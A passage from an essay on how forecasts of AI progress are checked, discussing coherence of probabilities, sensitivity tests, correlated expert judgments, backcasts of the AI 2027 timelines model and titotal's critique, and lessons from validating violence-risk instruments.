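The reason is visible on a plot with the 2028 probability on the horizontal axis and the 2030 probability on the vertical axis. The three possible outcomes are the corners of a triangle, at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The coherent forecasts are exactly the points in this triangle, and the penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner for the actual outcome. The forecast (0.5, 0.3) lies outside the triangle. The nearest point in the triangle, (0.4, 0.4), is closer to all three corners.

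The mathematician Bruno de Finetti began the study of this effect, using the squared penalty. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved that, under any continuous proper scoring rule, every incoherent forecast has a coherent rival that scores better whatever happens, and no coherent forecast has such a rival. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) describes later proofs that need weaker assumptions, such as proofs that don't require the total score to be a sum over events.

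The theorem guarantees only that *some* coherent forecast does better. A forecaster who gives the Automated Coder a 95% chance of arriving by 2028 and 97% by 2030 is coherent. If the Automated Coder has not arrived by the end of 2030, that forecaster's penalty is 1.84, more than five times the incoherent forecaster's.

A simulator that samples whole futures always produces coherent probabilities. Each run ends in exactly one outcome, so the shares of runs ending in each outcome can't be negative and must sum to 1, however bad the equations are. *AI Futures*, the unsigned study of AI's effects on society, nonetheless lists both properties among its validation results.

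Contradictions can come back when people summarise the output. *AI Futures* gives a 42% chance to a future called Adaptive Integration and 27% to another called Constrained Evolution, and describes democracy as surviving in both. That implies at least a 69% chance that democracy survives, but elsewhere the study gives 36.1%. De Finetti's second test, which *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) sets beside the first, is that no combination of bets at the forecaster's own prices should guarantee the forecaster a loss. Here a trader could pay 36.1 cents for a claim worth $1 if democracy survives, sell a claim worth $1 if either of the two futures occurs for 69 cents, and keep at least 32.9 cents whatever happened. The two descriptions may be loose labels for groups of scenarios in which democracy only sometimes survives, but then a reader cannot rely on them.

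In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked forecasters built on eight language models sets of logically related questions, and measured the profit a trader could guarantee by betting on their contradictions. Forecasters that contradicted themselves less tended to be more accurate. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for some checks, such as those on conditional probabilities, but other checks gave little indication of accuracy. The team also built a forecaster that corrected its own contradictions, but the corrections did not make it more accurate.

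This is compatible with the theorem, which concerns the total score over a set of related questions. In the example above, moving from 50% to 40% makes the 2028 forecast worse if the Automated Coder arrives by then, and only the gain on the 2030 question makes up for it. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports a method that improved both consistency and accuracy by revisiting the reasoning behind the conflicting forecasts. A contradiction is useful mainly as a sign of a mistake in that reasoning. Such contradictions are also becoming rarer, as most of the models tested in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) already handled nested and mutually exclusive events correctly. A simulator that is coherent by construction never produces them, even when its reasoning is mistaken, so its coherence is not evidence of its accuracy.

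### Stories without contradictions

Scenario writers check a storyline by asking whether all its parts could happen together. The Centre for Future Generations did this when it discarded inconsistent combinations of its nine parameters. The check removes impossible futures, but a great many mutually incompatible futures pass it, and at most one of them will happen.

Readers also tend to overestimate how likely a consistent story is. Adding a detail can't make a story more probable, because the detailed version is only one way the simpler version could come true. If a story has ten steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, the whole story has a 35% chance. Yet a detail that supplies a cause or a motive often makes the story more convincing. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the term "conjunction fallacy" for the error of judging the detailed version more probable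 than the simpler one. In one of their studies, a group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off diplomatic relations. A second group estimated the probability of a break in relations for any reason. The first group's average estimate was higher.

The same thing can happen with a simulator's output. If a modeller picks a typical run and describes it year by year, with the causes filled in, readers find it easier to believe than a probability distribution. But that exact run may be one of thousands, and its probability is tiny even if it ends in the most likely year.

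### 1.3 billion calculations

*AI Futures* gives its likeliest scenario, out of 64, a probability of 11.6%. If that figure were a simple share of 1.3 billion independent random draws, its standard error would be

√(0.116 × 0.884 / 1,331,478,896) ≈ 0.0000088,

or about 0.0009 percentage points. This measures how much the figure would change if someone ran the same program again with new random numbers. It would be just as small if every input were wrong.

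The number of draws is also doubtful. The study describes 64 scenarios × 26 years × 5,000 draws × 4 versions of the model, which comes to 33 million. Its larger total appears to count 160 parameters for each scenario and year. The correction hardly affects precision, since the standard error would still be under 0.006 points with 33 million draws, but the study's own validation missed an error that a reader could find by checking the multiplication.

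Multiplying the study's probabilities for the more likely answers to its six questions, as if they were independent, gives almost the same result, 11.3%. Those probabilities are 91.1% (AI progress keeps accelerating), 55.7% (artificial general intelligence does not arrive), 74.9% (AI displaces workers), 59.7% (AI stays under control), 77.9% (a few organisations control it) and 63.9% (authoritarian government spreads).

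The study attaches an uncertainty of ±16.9 points to the question about general intelligence. Varying only that input across this range changes the product from 7.9% to 14.7%. That is 3.4 points either way, nearly 4,000 times the standard error.

How the study set its inputs is a bigger problem. Its makers scored 120 pieces of evidence for quality and relevance. They started each hypothesis at even odds, and each piece of evidence shifted the logarithm of the odds by (quality − 0.5) × relevance. Bayes' rule instead requires the shift to depend on how much more likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. Under the study's formula, a careful survey that barely favours job losses counts for as much as an equally careful one that favours them overwhelmingly.

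### Stability under changed inputs

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs to see how much the output moves. It is the most useful internal check, especially when the output moves, because it then shows which inputs deserve more research.

Sensitivity analysis can miss how inputs interact if it changes only one at a time. In the three-parameter uplift model, lowering present uplift to 1.2x and lengthening the doubling time to 7 months each delay the Automated Coder by a year or less. Together they delay it by about two years, because the model multiplies their effects.

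Changing the numbers also doesn't change the equations. If coding uplift levelled off at 15x, it would never reach the 20x that Kokotajlo uses as the threshold for an Automated Coder. No choice of present uplift and doubling time would produce this plateau, because an exponential curve never levels off.

*AI Futures* went a little further and tested its 22 causal links at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times their original strength. It reports that the same three broad futures emerged every time. But all four versions have the same links, pointing in the same directions, between answers to the same six questions, so the test can't show whether the study left out a question that matters. Stability alone also doesn't show accuracy, since a program that printed "May 2028" whatever its inputs would be stable too.

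### Agreement among experts

How much an agreement among experts is worth depends on how far their errors are independent. Suppose n experts have errors of the same typical size, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then as good as that of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent experts. If ρ is zero, three experts count as three. If ρ is 0.5, three count as 1.5, and a hundred count as slightly less than two. Asking more people who have read the same papers and talked to each other soon stops helping.

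In the AI Futures Model, for example, the forecasters' estimates of some inputs are not independent. One input is how many times better the research taste of the best researchers is than that of the median researcher. The three forecasters' median estimates in August 2026 were close, at 4 (Lifland), 4.35 (Halstead) and 4 (Kokotajlo). But Lifland had just raised his from 3.7 because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research, and Lifland and colleagues report that the same evaluation influenced Halstead's. If the evaluation is misleading, two of the three estimates are affected. Kokotajlo had also lengthened his estimate of the doubling time for coding uplift partly out of deference to Lifland.

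These three used the same equations and much of the same evidence, yet their median dates for the Automated Coder differed by 26 months. Disagreement is more informative when people share this much. Someone with a different background might well have given a median outside their range.

### Three methods with similar dates

The August 2026 update also reported that the AI Futures Model gave similar dates for the Automated Coder whether it was anchored to time horizons, coding uplift or revenue. Lifland and colleagues took this as a somewhat encouraging sign that their forecasts were robust. Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods had agreed "independently", and made his forecast slightly more confident.

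This argument has some merit. METR measures time horizons by testing AI systems on tasks, estimates of uplift come largely from surveys of engineers, and revenue comes from customers. A flaw in METR's tasks would distort the time horizons but not revenue. Kokotajlo also reports that he guessed the parameters without working out what dates they implied.

But the methods differ in only one part of the model. The part that converts AI capability into coding labour has three free settings:

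- **Starting point.** Estimated present uplift fixes this one, whichever method the forecaster uses.
- **Shape.** This determines whether AI takes over coding tasks gradually or nearly all at once.
- **Finishing point.** This is the capability level at which AI can do the full range of coding tasks.

The time-horizon and revenue methods each supply a finishing point. The uplift method supplies the present growth rate of uplift, from which the model calculates the finishing point. All three methods share the estimate of present uplift, the S-shaped automation curve, the projections of computing power and the feedback from faster research. Halstead noted that the group had not updated its input series since the previous December, and that his own expectations for spending on AI had since risen. Any resulting error would affect all three methods.

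The same people also made the judgments that each method needs. Nobody knows how much revenue the leading company will have when it automates coding, so the forecasters guessed. Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing tenfold a year for several years, but they expected growth to slow and used medians of 5-fold to 7-fold a year. If revenue had to rise a hundredfold to reach the threshold, that choice alone would delay the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by about 4 to 10 months. A few such choices, each reasonable, could bring the forecasts from three methods closer together without anyone intending it.

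Kokotajlo saw further convergence in a comparison with the AI 2027 scenario. If events continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and if they continued at 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. But he had helped write the scenario, so the comparison adds little independent evidence.

Methods can agree closely and still share a large error. Suppose, for illustration, that the error in each of the three methods' dates has a shared part, with a standard deviation of 18 months, and an independent part, with a standard deviation of 6 months. The earliest and latest dates will typically be about 10 months apart, because the distance between them depends only on the independent part. Averaging the dates leaves the shared part in place, so it reduces the typical error only from 19.0 months to 18.3. The correlation between the errors is 0.9, so by the formula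 above the three methods are worth 1.07 independent ones.

Agreement between methods is strong evidence when they would probably have disagreed if they were wrong. The August forecasts came from three versions of one model, so their agreement is best treated as a modest check on the choice of anchor. Agreement among three teams with separate data and models, each of which fixed its assumptions before seeing the others' dates, would be much stronger evidence. The August forecasts assigned a low probability to the speedup in AI progress that METR later estimated. If METR is right, those forecasts shared an error that comparing the three anchors did not reveal.

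### Internal checks presented as validation

*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 simulations populated by language-model agents. Researchers had validated 15 of them solely by subjective means, such as asking people, or in some cases another language model, whether the agents' behaviour was believable. Others tested internal consistency, for instance by rewording the prompts or by naming the countries in a simulated war that were anonymous in the basic version. Larooij and Törnberg call it debatable whether such tests validate a model or merely verify its basic functioning. They found that none of the studies included the sensitivity analysis needed to judge reliability, and that most relied on a single run.

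Comparing simulations with real data did not always help, because researchers often compared the wrong thing. They built several simulations of social media to show how a platform's design affects its users, but checked whether the simulated posts were worded like real ones. When and how users react to each other matters more for that purpose.

Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, reviewed 74 more recent studies and sorted the uses of these simulations by the evidence each requires. They see high value in serious games. They accept simulations as a source of hypotheses if the patterns persist when the random seed, prompt wording or language model changes, and if data could in principle refute them. They consider precise numerical prediction "methodologically unsupported" for now. They also warn of "physics washing", in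 which a rigorous simulated environment makes agents seem credible even though nobody has properly validated their behaviour. Judgment-based simulators carry a similar risk, because using a guessed parameter in a differential equation can make it look measured.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market of AI companies, customers, funders and a regulator to study what happens when benchmark makers keep their test questions private. In runs with language-model agents, privacy narrowed the gap between benchmark scores and customer satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on three. A version that replaced the language models with simple rules showed the same direction of change on 12 of the 13. The team points out that both versions use the same scoring system, so their agreement does not test that system. The three anchors of the AI Futures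 Model present the same difficulty.

Dave and colleagues' validation appendix also shows why a single run is not enough. In one run, they announced a cheap and powerful open model to the simulated companies, and four of the five closed-source companies raised their research share by 3 to 9 percentage points. In three repeats with the same set-up, the changes ranged from −8 to +4 points, so they drew no conclusion. They place all of this evidence at the lower levels of a hierarchy that has the prediction of new real-world data at the top. Their table of validation techniques lists "None" for comparisons with an observable system. They therefore write that the simulation "predicts no real market" and offer their results as hypotheses for others to test.

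## Agreement with past data

In a backcast, the modeller runs the model over past years as if forecasting them, then compares the output with what happened. This tests the model against outside evidence, which checks of internal consistency do not. For example, an internally consistent simulator might imply that the AI systems of 2020 could do a day's programming, and comparison with the record would show that this is false.

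Passing a backcast is still much weaker evidence than a successful forecast, because the modeller already knows the answers. Anyone who built a model of AI progress in 2025 had seen the data up to then, chose equations that fit it, and probably set the inputs with it in mind. Suppose someone gives a simulator a 20% chance of being roughly right, and a roughly right simulator would match the past 95% of the time. If a wrong one would match only 30% of the time, then by Bayes' rule a match raises the 20% to 44%. But if the modeller would have kept adjusting a wrong simulator until it matched, so that 90% of wrong ones do, a match raises it only to 21%. Failing a backcast is more informative, since a modeller who knew the answers and still missed them has probably made a mistake.

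Modellers can make the test harder by setting the parameters on one part of the record and testing the model on the rest. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which describes the model behind AI 2027, left no data for such a test because it used all of it to estimate the doubling time of the time horizon. METR's measurements gave about 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months from 2024 onwards, and a separate set of coding tasks gave 2.5 months. Lifland and Jurkovic weighed these estimates and chose 4.5 months.

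If the modellers had used data only up to the end of 2023 and assumed a doubling every 7 months, they would have expected time horizons to grow fourfold in the next 14 months. At the faster rate that METR measured for that period, time horizons grew sixteenfold. This test would have shown how far off an extrapolated trend can be after little more than a year. It works properly only once, because a modeller who checks the held-back data, changes the model and checks again is fitting the model to those data too.

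### A time horizon that becomes infinite

The AI 2027 timelines model was not backcast before publication. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal backcast it in June 2025, focusing on the simpler of its two methods. That method extends the trend in time horizons until they are long enough for a superhuman coder.

Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth in time horizons, 45% to faster growth and 10% to slower growth, before counting any effect of AI on the speed of research. In the faster case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take

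T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹T = T(1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds T/0.1. With T at 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. Counting from April 2025, the time horizon becomes infinite at the start of 2029. Solving for the horizon H after t months, from a starting value H₀, gives

H = H₀ × (1 − 0.1t/T)^(−6.58),

where −6.58 is log 2 / log 0.9. The starting horizon was 15 minutes, at an 80% success rate.

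| Date | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| April 2026 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| April 2027 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| April 2028 | 64 hours | 5 working years |
| October 2028 | 161 hours | 6,800 working years |
| January 2029 | 256 hours | infinite |

For dates after that, the formula stops making sense. When titotal entered 2030, the answer was a complex number.

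The starting time horizon does not appear in T/0.1, so it does not affect the date when the curve reaches infinity. If the best AI in April 2025 had a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter than the real 15 minutes, the curve would reach 10 working years, Lifland's median requirement for a superhuman coder, only 8 months later.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, from December 2025, accepts this arithmetic but objects to changing the starting horizon alone. It argues that the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, so a much weaker AI should also start with a much longer doubling time. Extending the 10% rule backwards, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need 16 years for its next doubling and 163 years to reach an infinite horizon. This answers the nanosecond example, but it also means that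 the date depends heavily on T and on the 10%. The curve reaches infinity after 90 months at 5% and after 30 months at 15%, and the original simulation did not vary this percentage.

The group's main argument for a curve of this kind is conceptual. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. If such an AI is possible, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. But the argument does not establish when that happens, or how much shorter each doubling would be than the last. It also depends on how the horizon is defined, since an AI's success rate might keep falling on longer tasks even while it outperforms people on all of them. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* later offered a researcher's judgment that growth was already well into this faster phase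 for software tasks whose results are easy to check.

### Running the model backwards

The simulation also had a multiplier for how much AI speeds up AI research, with 1 meaning no effect. It started at about 1.1, and Lifland's median estimate for its value when a superhuman coder arrives was 8.5. When titotal extended the calculation into the past, the multiplier for 2022 was about 0.6. Taken literally, this means that AI tools slowed researchers down in 2022 and that research then sped up by more than half in about three years. This contradicts an estimate by Jurkovic, one of the model's makers, who had estimated that the AI tools of 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster than it would have been without them.

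The cause was a programming error. Lifland had meant the part of the multiplier above 1 to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5, but the code applied the growth to the whole multiplier. Let p be the fraction of the way to a superhuman coder. The code calculated 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^p, when it should have calculated 1 + 0.1 × (7.5/0.1)^p. The group puts the whole distance at roughly 60 months of progress at the 2024 rate, which gives these values:

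| Point on the path | Published code | Intended formula |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months of progress before the start | 0.60 | 1.03 |
| Start | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Halfway to a superhuman coder | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| Superhuman coder | 8.50 | 8.50 |

The error made the model's progress too slow in the past and too fast in the future. Correcting it made the median date for a superhuman coder about nine months later. The code had run without error messages and its probabilities were coherent, so this is a clear example of a backcast revealing a fault that internal checks can miss.

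The group then tested the corrected formula. Before looking at the result, it collected estimates of the multiplier for past AI systems from six people: Lifland, Kokotajlo, Jurkovic and three scholars working with the group. The AI Futures Project reports that the new backcast was within the uncertainty of these estimates. Collecting them first was good practice, but the test was easy to pass. The group had set the curve to equal the six people's average of 1.09 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The intended formula can only fall towards 1 at earlier dates, so every past value had to lie between 1 and 1.09. No one had measured the true values either, so the test compared the formula with the opinions of people close to its makers.

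Time horizons, at least, are measured. In METR's data, GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in mid-2020, has an 80% time horizon of about 2 seconds, 8.8 doublings below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes. Leaving out AI's effect on research, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months puts the 2-second horizon in November 2021, about 17 months too late. If each earlier doubling took longer, as the 10% rule implies, the date is mid-2019, about a year too early.

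After the group corrected the code, its fuller calculation also favoured the faster-than-exponential curve, while the exponential curve fitted the earliest systems less well than before. The group attributes much of the good fit to luck, since nobody had tested it before publication. It also gives little weight to systems from before GPT-3.5, because METR measured them on a different set of very short tasks, and it doubts that GPT-3 had any meaningful 80% horizon. These doubts about the data are reasonable, but they apply equally to the good fit. Without the earliest systems, little in the record could distinguish the two curves.

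### Two curves through the same points

A record can be too short to choose between models even when every measurement is accurate, a problem known as underdetermination. To show this, titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three parameters. One followed the AI 2027 rule, but the fitting program chose the numbers: a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling of 0.3855 years and a reduction of 8.38% per doubling. With t in years, this is approximately

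H = 9.5 minutes × (1 − 0.217t)^(−7.92).

The other curve, which titotal called "quadexp", speeds up more gently:

H = 9.5 minutes × 2^(2.17t + 0.1t²).

| Years from the start of the simulation | Shrinking doubling times | Quadexp |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1.7 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| −2 | 33 seconds | 37 seconds |
| 0 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| 2 | 14.5 hours | 4.2 hours |
| 4 | 800 working years | 5 working weeks |
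| 4.6 | infinite | 4 working months |

The curves are nearly identical over the six years of data and then diverge sharply. By late 2029, one has an infinite time horizon and the other has reached tasks that take a few months. Both grow faster than exponentially, so evidence that growth is speeding up would not show which is right. The group agreed with this part of the critique and wrote that it would have suited the group's own blog.

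The same problem affected the model's other method, which began with RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to the best AI scores, which had reached about 0.6, to forecast when scores would reach 1.5, roughly the level of the best human experts. They assumed that scores would level off at around 2.0, and the curve passed 1.5 in 2026. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data as well, it came out close to the scores AI had already achieved, so the curve never reached 1.5.

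Lifland and Jurkovic had good reason to reject such a low ceiling, since human experts had scored far above it. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* reasonably defends using such knowledge to set the ceiling. But the scores alone could not establish that AI would surpass the best experts, so that conclusion depends on the assumed ceiling. The forecasters also entered their own dates into the simulation, partly informed by the date from the curve, instead of using that date directly.

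### Eleven points and fourteen parameters

Adding parameters to a model can improve its fit to the past while making its forecasts worse. Suppose an AI's true score on some test rises by one point a year, from 1 in year 1 to 4 in year 4, but imperfect measurements give 1.2, 1.8, 3.2 and 3.8. The best straight line, which has two parameters, misses these measurements by up to 0.24 points. It gives 4.8 for year 5 and 5.7 for year 6, close to the true 5 and 6. A cubic curve, which has four parameters, passes through all four measurements exactly but gives 2.0 for year 5 and −3.8 for year 6. Its forecasts are worse because it fits the measurement errors as well as the trend, which is called overfitting.

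Titotal counted 6 parameters in a simplified version of the time-horizon method, 9 in the full version, and about 14 in the method with RE-Bench. METR's record had 11 data points, to which METR had fitted only a plain exponential. A flexible curve with 11 free parameters can pass through 11 points exactly, and one with 14 can usually do so in infinitely many ways that give different forecasts.

Yet the published AI 2027 model did not fit past data very well. One of titotal's complaints was that its median curves fitted badly, because Lifland and Jurkovic had chosen most of the parameters by judgment rather than fitting them to the 11 points. Extra parameters also make a model of this kind harder to check, because with 14 judgments it is hard to tell which one caused a bad backcast, or whether errors cancelled out in a good one.

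The group replied that it values simplicity, but that leaving these factors out of the model would mean accounting for them by intuition, which would be less transparent. That is a good reason to include them in a model meant to explain its makers' reasoning, but it doesn't make 11 data points a better test of the model.

### The AI 2027 graph

Many readers judged the model's fit from a graph that the model had not produced. The graph, on the AI 2027 website, showed METR's data with a curve rising to a superhuman coder in March 2027. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, whereas the simulation used 10%. Lifland had drawn the curve as a simplified illustration and ran out of time to replace it with output from the simulation.

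The graph also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes when METR's figure was 15, and it left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which would have made the fit look worse. Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, posted a version that labeled 50% time horizons as 80%, and corrected it after titotal pointed out the error. Much later, the group found that the code for the curve had applied the 15% to doublings of the logarithm of the time horizon instead of doublings of the horizon itself.

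The errors in the graph mattered because the authors compared new results with its curve. Alexander wrote that OpenAI's latest models were on the faster trend that the group had predicted. Kokotajlo called the new data consistent with the prediction but said it was far too early to tell. The AI Futures Project has since apologised for the errors and published a corrected graph. It argues, however, that the new results would have looked like stronger evidence for early dates if the original graph had shown the model's central run, which had lower time horizons in 2025 than the illustrated curve.

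The group may be right about the direction. But new data can test a model only against what it forecast, and nobody had published the forecast curve in advance. Working out afterwards which curve the data should have supported reintroduces the hindsight that makes backcasts weak.

### What the December 2025 model changed

Fixing the faults found by two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, and making a few smaller improvements moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder under the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid each critic $500.

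The AI Futures Model, which replaced the old model that month, dropped RE-Bench. It added diminishing returns to research and the need for computing power to run experiments. With median parameters and faster-than-exponential growth, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. AI's effect on research before the superhuman coder arrives, the part of the old model whose backcast had looked worst, is smaller in the new model, and the group attributes about two of the five years to this change.

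The new model kept the rule that doublings get progressively easier. To check the 10% reduction per doubling, Lifland estimated how much harder some doublings are than others, without knowing what his answers would imply. Comparing the step from 1 to 4 hours with the step from 1 to 4 weeks implied a reduction of about 7%, and comparing 1 to 4 weeks with 1 to 4 years implied about 30%. The group tried other formulas, found none that was equally simple and clearly better, and settled on a median of 8%, partly because 30% gave a poor backcast. By then the group also favoured an initial doubling time of 5.5 to 6 months. With these figures, the time horizon would reach infinity in about six years instead of under four, if effective compute keeps growing at a steady rate.

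Using a backcast to rule out 30% was sensible, but it counts as fitting. The 8% was chosen partly using past time horizons, so they are no longer an independent test of it.

### What a sound backcast would need

A more convincing test would start with an information cutoff. The modeller picks a date, such as the end of 2022, and uses only the data, papers and opinions available by then. The modeller then freezes the model, scores its output for 2023, moves the cutoff forward a year and repeats the test. Using several cutoffs shows whether the errors are typical and how fast they grow as the model predicts further ahead.

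The cutoff date has to apply to the choice of measure as well as to the data. METR published its time-horizon trend only in March 2025, so nobody in 2022 could have extrapolated it. Including this trend in the data given to a 2022 modeller means using hindsight to select a measure that turned out to grow smoothly.

The people supplying the judgments should not know the outcome either. Lifland's blind estimates met a weaker condition, since he did not know how his answers would affect the model but did know how AI had developed. Almost anyone qualified to judge AI research in 2022 now knows what followed. Organisers could disguise the subject by removing names and dates and rescaling the numbers, but experts may still recognise a famous trend, and they would be unable to apply much of the knowledge that makes their judgment useful.

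Older and less familiar technologies are easier to disguise, and their outcomes are complete. A test on jet aircraft, for example, could reveal whether a simulator anticipates a plateau. The official speed record rose from about 600 miles per hour in 1945 to about 2,070 in 1965. At that growth rate, it would have passed 80,000 after another 60 years, but the actual record, set in 1976, is about 2,190. A model built in 1965 could have had an excellent backcast and still missed the plateau. Organisers would need to choose the technologies by a fixed rule, because the ones that come to mind first are mostly those that kept improving. Success on these technologies would support the general method of building simulators from expert judgment, but would provide little evidence for the particular equations of an AI model.

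A language model trained only on text from before a cutoff date could give better estimates than people in one respect, because its training data would not include the outcome. Researchers could use it to estimate every parameter in a simulator, run the simulator, and repeat this for many cutoff dates and technologies. Telling a current model to pretend that it is 2020 is no substitute, because its training data includes later events.

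Information from after a model's training cutoff can still reach it. Web pages with old dates often contain later edits, and people who know the outcome may write the examples used to train the model to answer questions. The wording of a question can also reveal later developments, as when asking a model with a 2018 cutoff about the future of large language models reveals that they became important. Researchers could check for leaks by asking about events soon after the cutoff that nobody could have predicted, such as the winner of a close election. If the model does much better than chance, later information has leaked.

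There is also less old text to train on, so the judge may be weak, and a bad result might be due more to the judge than to the simulator. A good result would be evidence for the simulator combined with that judge, but it would not show that Lifland's or Kokotajlo's parameters are accurate. To use such a result, a forecaster would have to train a new judge in the same way on text up to the present and use its parameter estimates in the simulator.

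## Structured judgment validated in other fields

Backcasts are weak tests, but experience in two other fields shows that models built from judgment can be validated. Forensic psychologists have compared structured judgments about violence with what thousands of people later did, and risk analysts have scored panels of experts on questions with known answers. Both had advantages that AI forecasters only partly share.

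### Judging who will become violent

Hospitals and courts often have to decide whether to release someone who has been violent. Since the late 1980s, clinicians have mostly used structured instruments for this instead of general impressions. In an actuarial instrument, a formula turns ratings of risk factors into a score or probability. In structured professional judgment, a manual lists the factors to consider, but the assessor decides what they add up to. The most studied instrument of this second kind is the HCR-20, named after its historical, clinical and risk management factors. Its version 2, from 1997, works as follows:

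1. The assessor gathers evidence about the person from files and interviews.
2. The assessor rates 20 risk factors as absent (0), possibly or partly present (1) or definitely present (2). Ten concern the past, such as earlier violence, five concern the person's present mental state, and five concern future circumstances, such as whether the person's plans are realistic.
3. The assessor weighs the factors and judges the overall risk to be low, moderate or high. The manual advises against adding up the ratings to reach this judgment.

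*Evaluation of a Model of Violence Risk Assessment Among Forensic Psychiatric Patients* (Douglas, Ogloff and Hart, 2003) tested its model on 100 patients who had been found not guilty because of a mental disorder and later released from hospital. Two trained raters used only the files as they stood at discharge. Other researchers, who did not see the ratings, searched later records for violence. Over an average of 43 months, 22 of the 100 patients committed, attempted or threatened violence. The raters worked several years after the releases, so this was a backcast, but it had a strict information cutoff and raters who did not know the outcomes, which AI modellers would find very hard to arrange.

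Both raters had the same files, manual and training. They both assessed 50 of the patients and gave the same overall rating to 35. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so researchers use kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it was 0.61, which is usually considered good. Kappa varied much more for single factors. It was at least 0.70 for eight of the ten historical factors, but ranged from 0.01 to 0.54 for the five about the future, so on one of those five the raters agreed only about as often as expected by chance.

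### The area under the curve

Researchers mostly measure how well such ratings predict violence by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who became violent had a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a hospital releases five people. Two become violent, one rated high and the other low. The other three were rated moderate, low and low. That gives six pairs of one violent and one non-violent person. The violent person rated high ranks above all three non-violent people, for 3 points. The violent person rated low ranks below the moderate one and ties with the two low ones, for half a point each. The total is 4 points from 6 pairs, so the AUC is 4/6, or 0.67.

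The AUC depends only on the order of the ratings. If "high", "moderate" and "low" stand for probabilities of 60%, 40% and 30%, the hospital should expect 1.9 of the five to become violent, which is close to the actual two. If they stand for 95%, 85% and 80%, it should expect 4.2. The second set is far too high, but the AUC is 0.67 for both.

### What the large reviews found

Douglas and colleagues found AUCs between 0.68 and 0.74 for the overall ratings, depending on the type of violence. Larger reviews have found similar figures. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined 73 samples totalling 24,847 people from 13 countries. The median AUC for tools designed to predict violence was 0.72. These tools gave a moderate or high rating to 92% of the people who became violent, and a low rating to 36% of those who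 did not.

In the median sample, 32% of people became violent. At that rate, a tool with this accuracy would rate about 730 of 1,000 people as moderate or high risk and the other 270 as low risk. About 40% of those rated moderate or high would become violent, only modestly above the overall 32%, compared with about 9% of those rated low. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the tools identify low-risk people well but should not be the sole basis for detaining someone.

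Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed 50 studies covering 10,460 patients after discharge. Version 2 of the HCR-20 had a pooled AUC of 0.69 for violent reoffending. Its ten historical factors alone did about as well, at 0.72, so its other ratings, on which assessors agree least, may have added little. Only one of the 50 studies checked calibration.

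That omission can hide large errors. *Discrimination and Calibration Properties of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide–Revised* (Wirove, Olver and Haag, 2022) tested an actuarial tool on people in Alberta whom courts had found not criminally responsible. The tool ranked them well by risk of violence over 5 and 10 years, but substantially overestimated how many would become violent. Researchers can correct such an error by adjusting the tool's probabilities to the new population, because they have outcome data for it. An AI simulator could have the same fault. It might correctly predict that AI will automate coding before it automates the choice of experiments, yet put both dates years too early. Almost any model gets that order right, and a government planning its response needs the dates.

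Structure seems to improve prediction. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) analysed 31 studies with 45,673 judgments and found that the tools' total scores predicted offending better than unstructured opinion. It is less clear whether assessors should make the final judgment. Douglas and colleagues found that the overall judgment improved on the summed ratings. But *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) found that when assessors using actuarial tools replaced the tool's risk level with their own, the AUC for those cases fell from 0.67 to 0.59.

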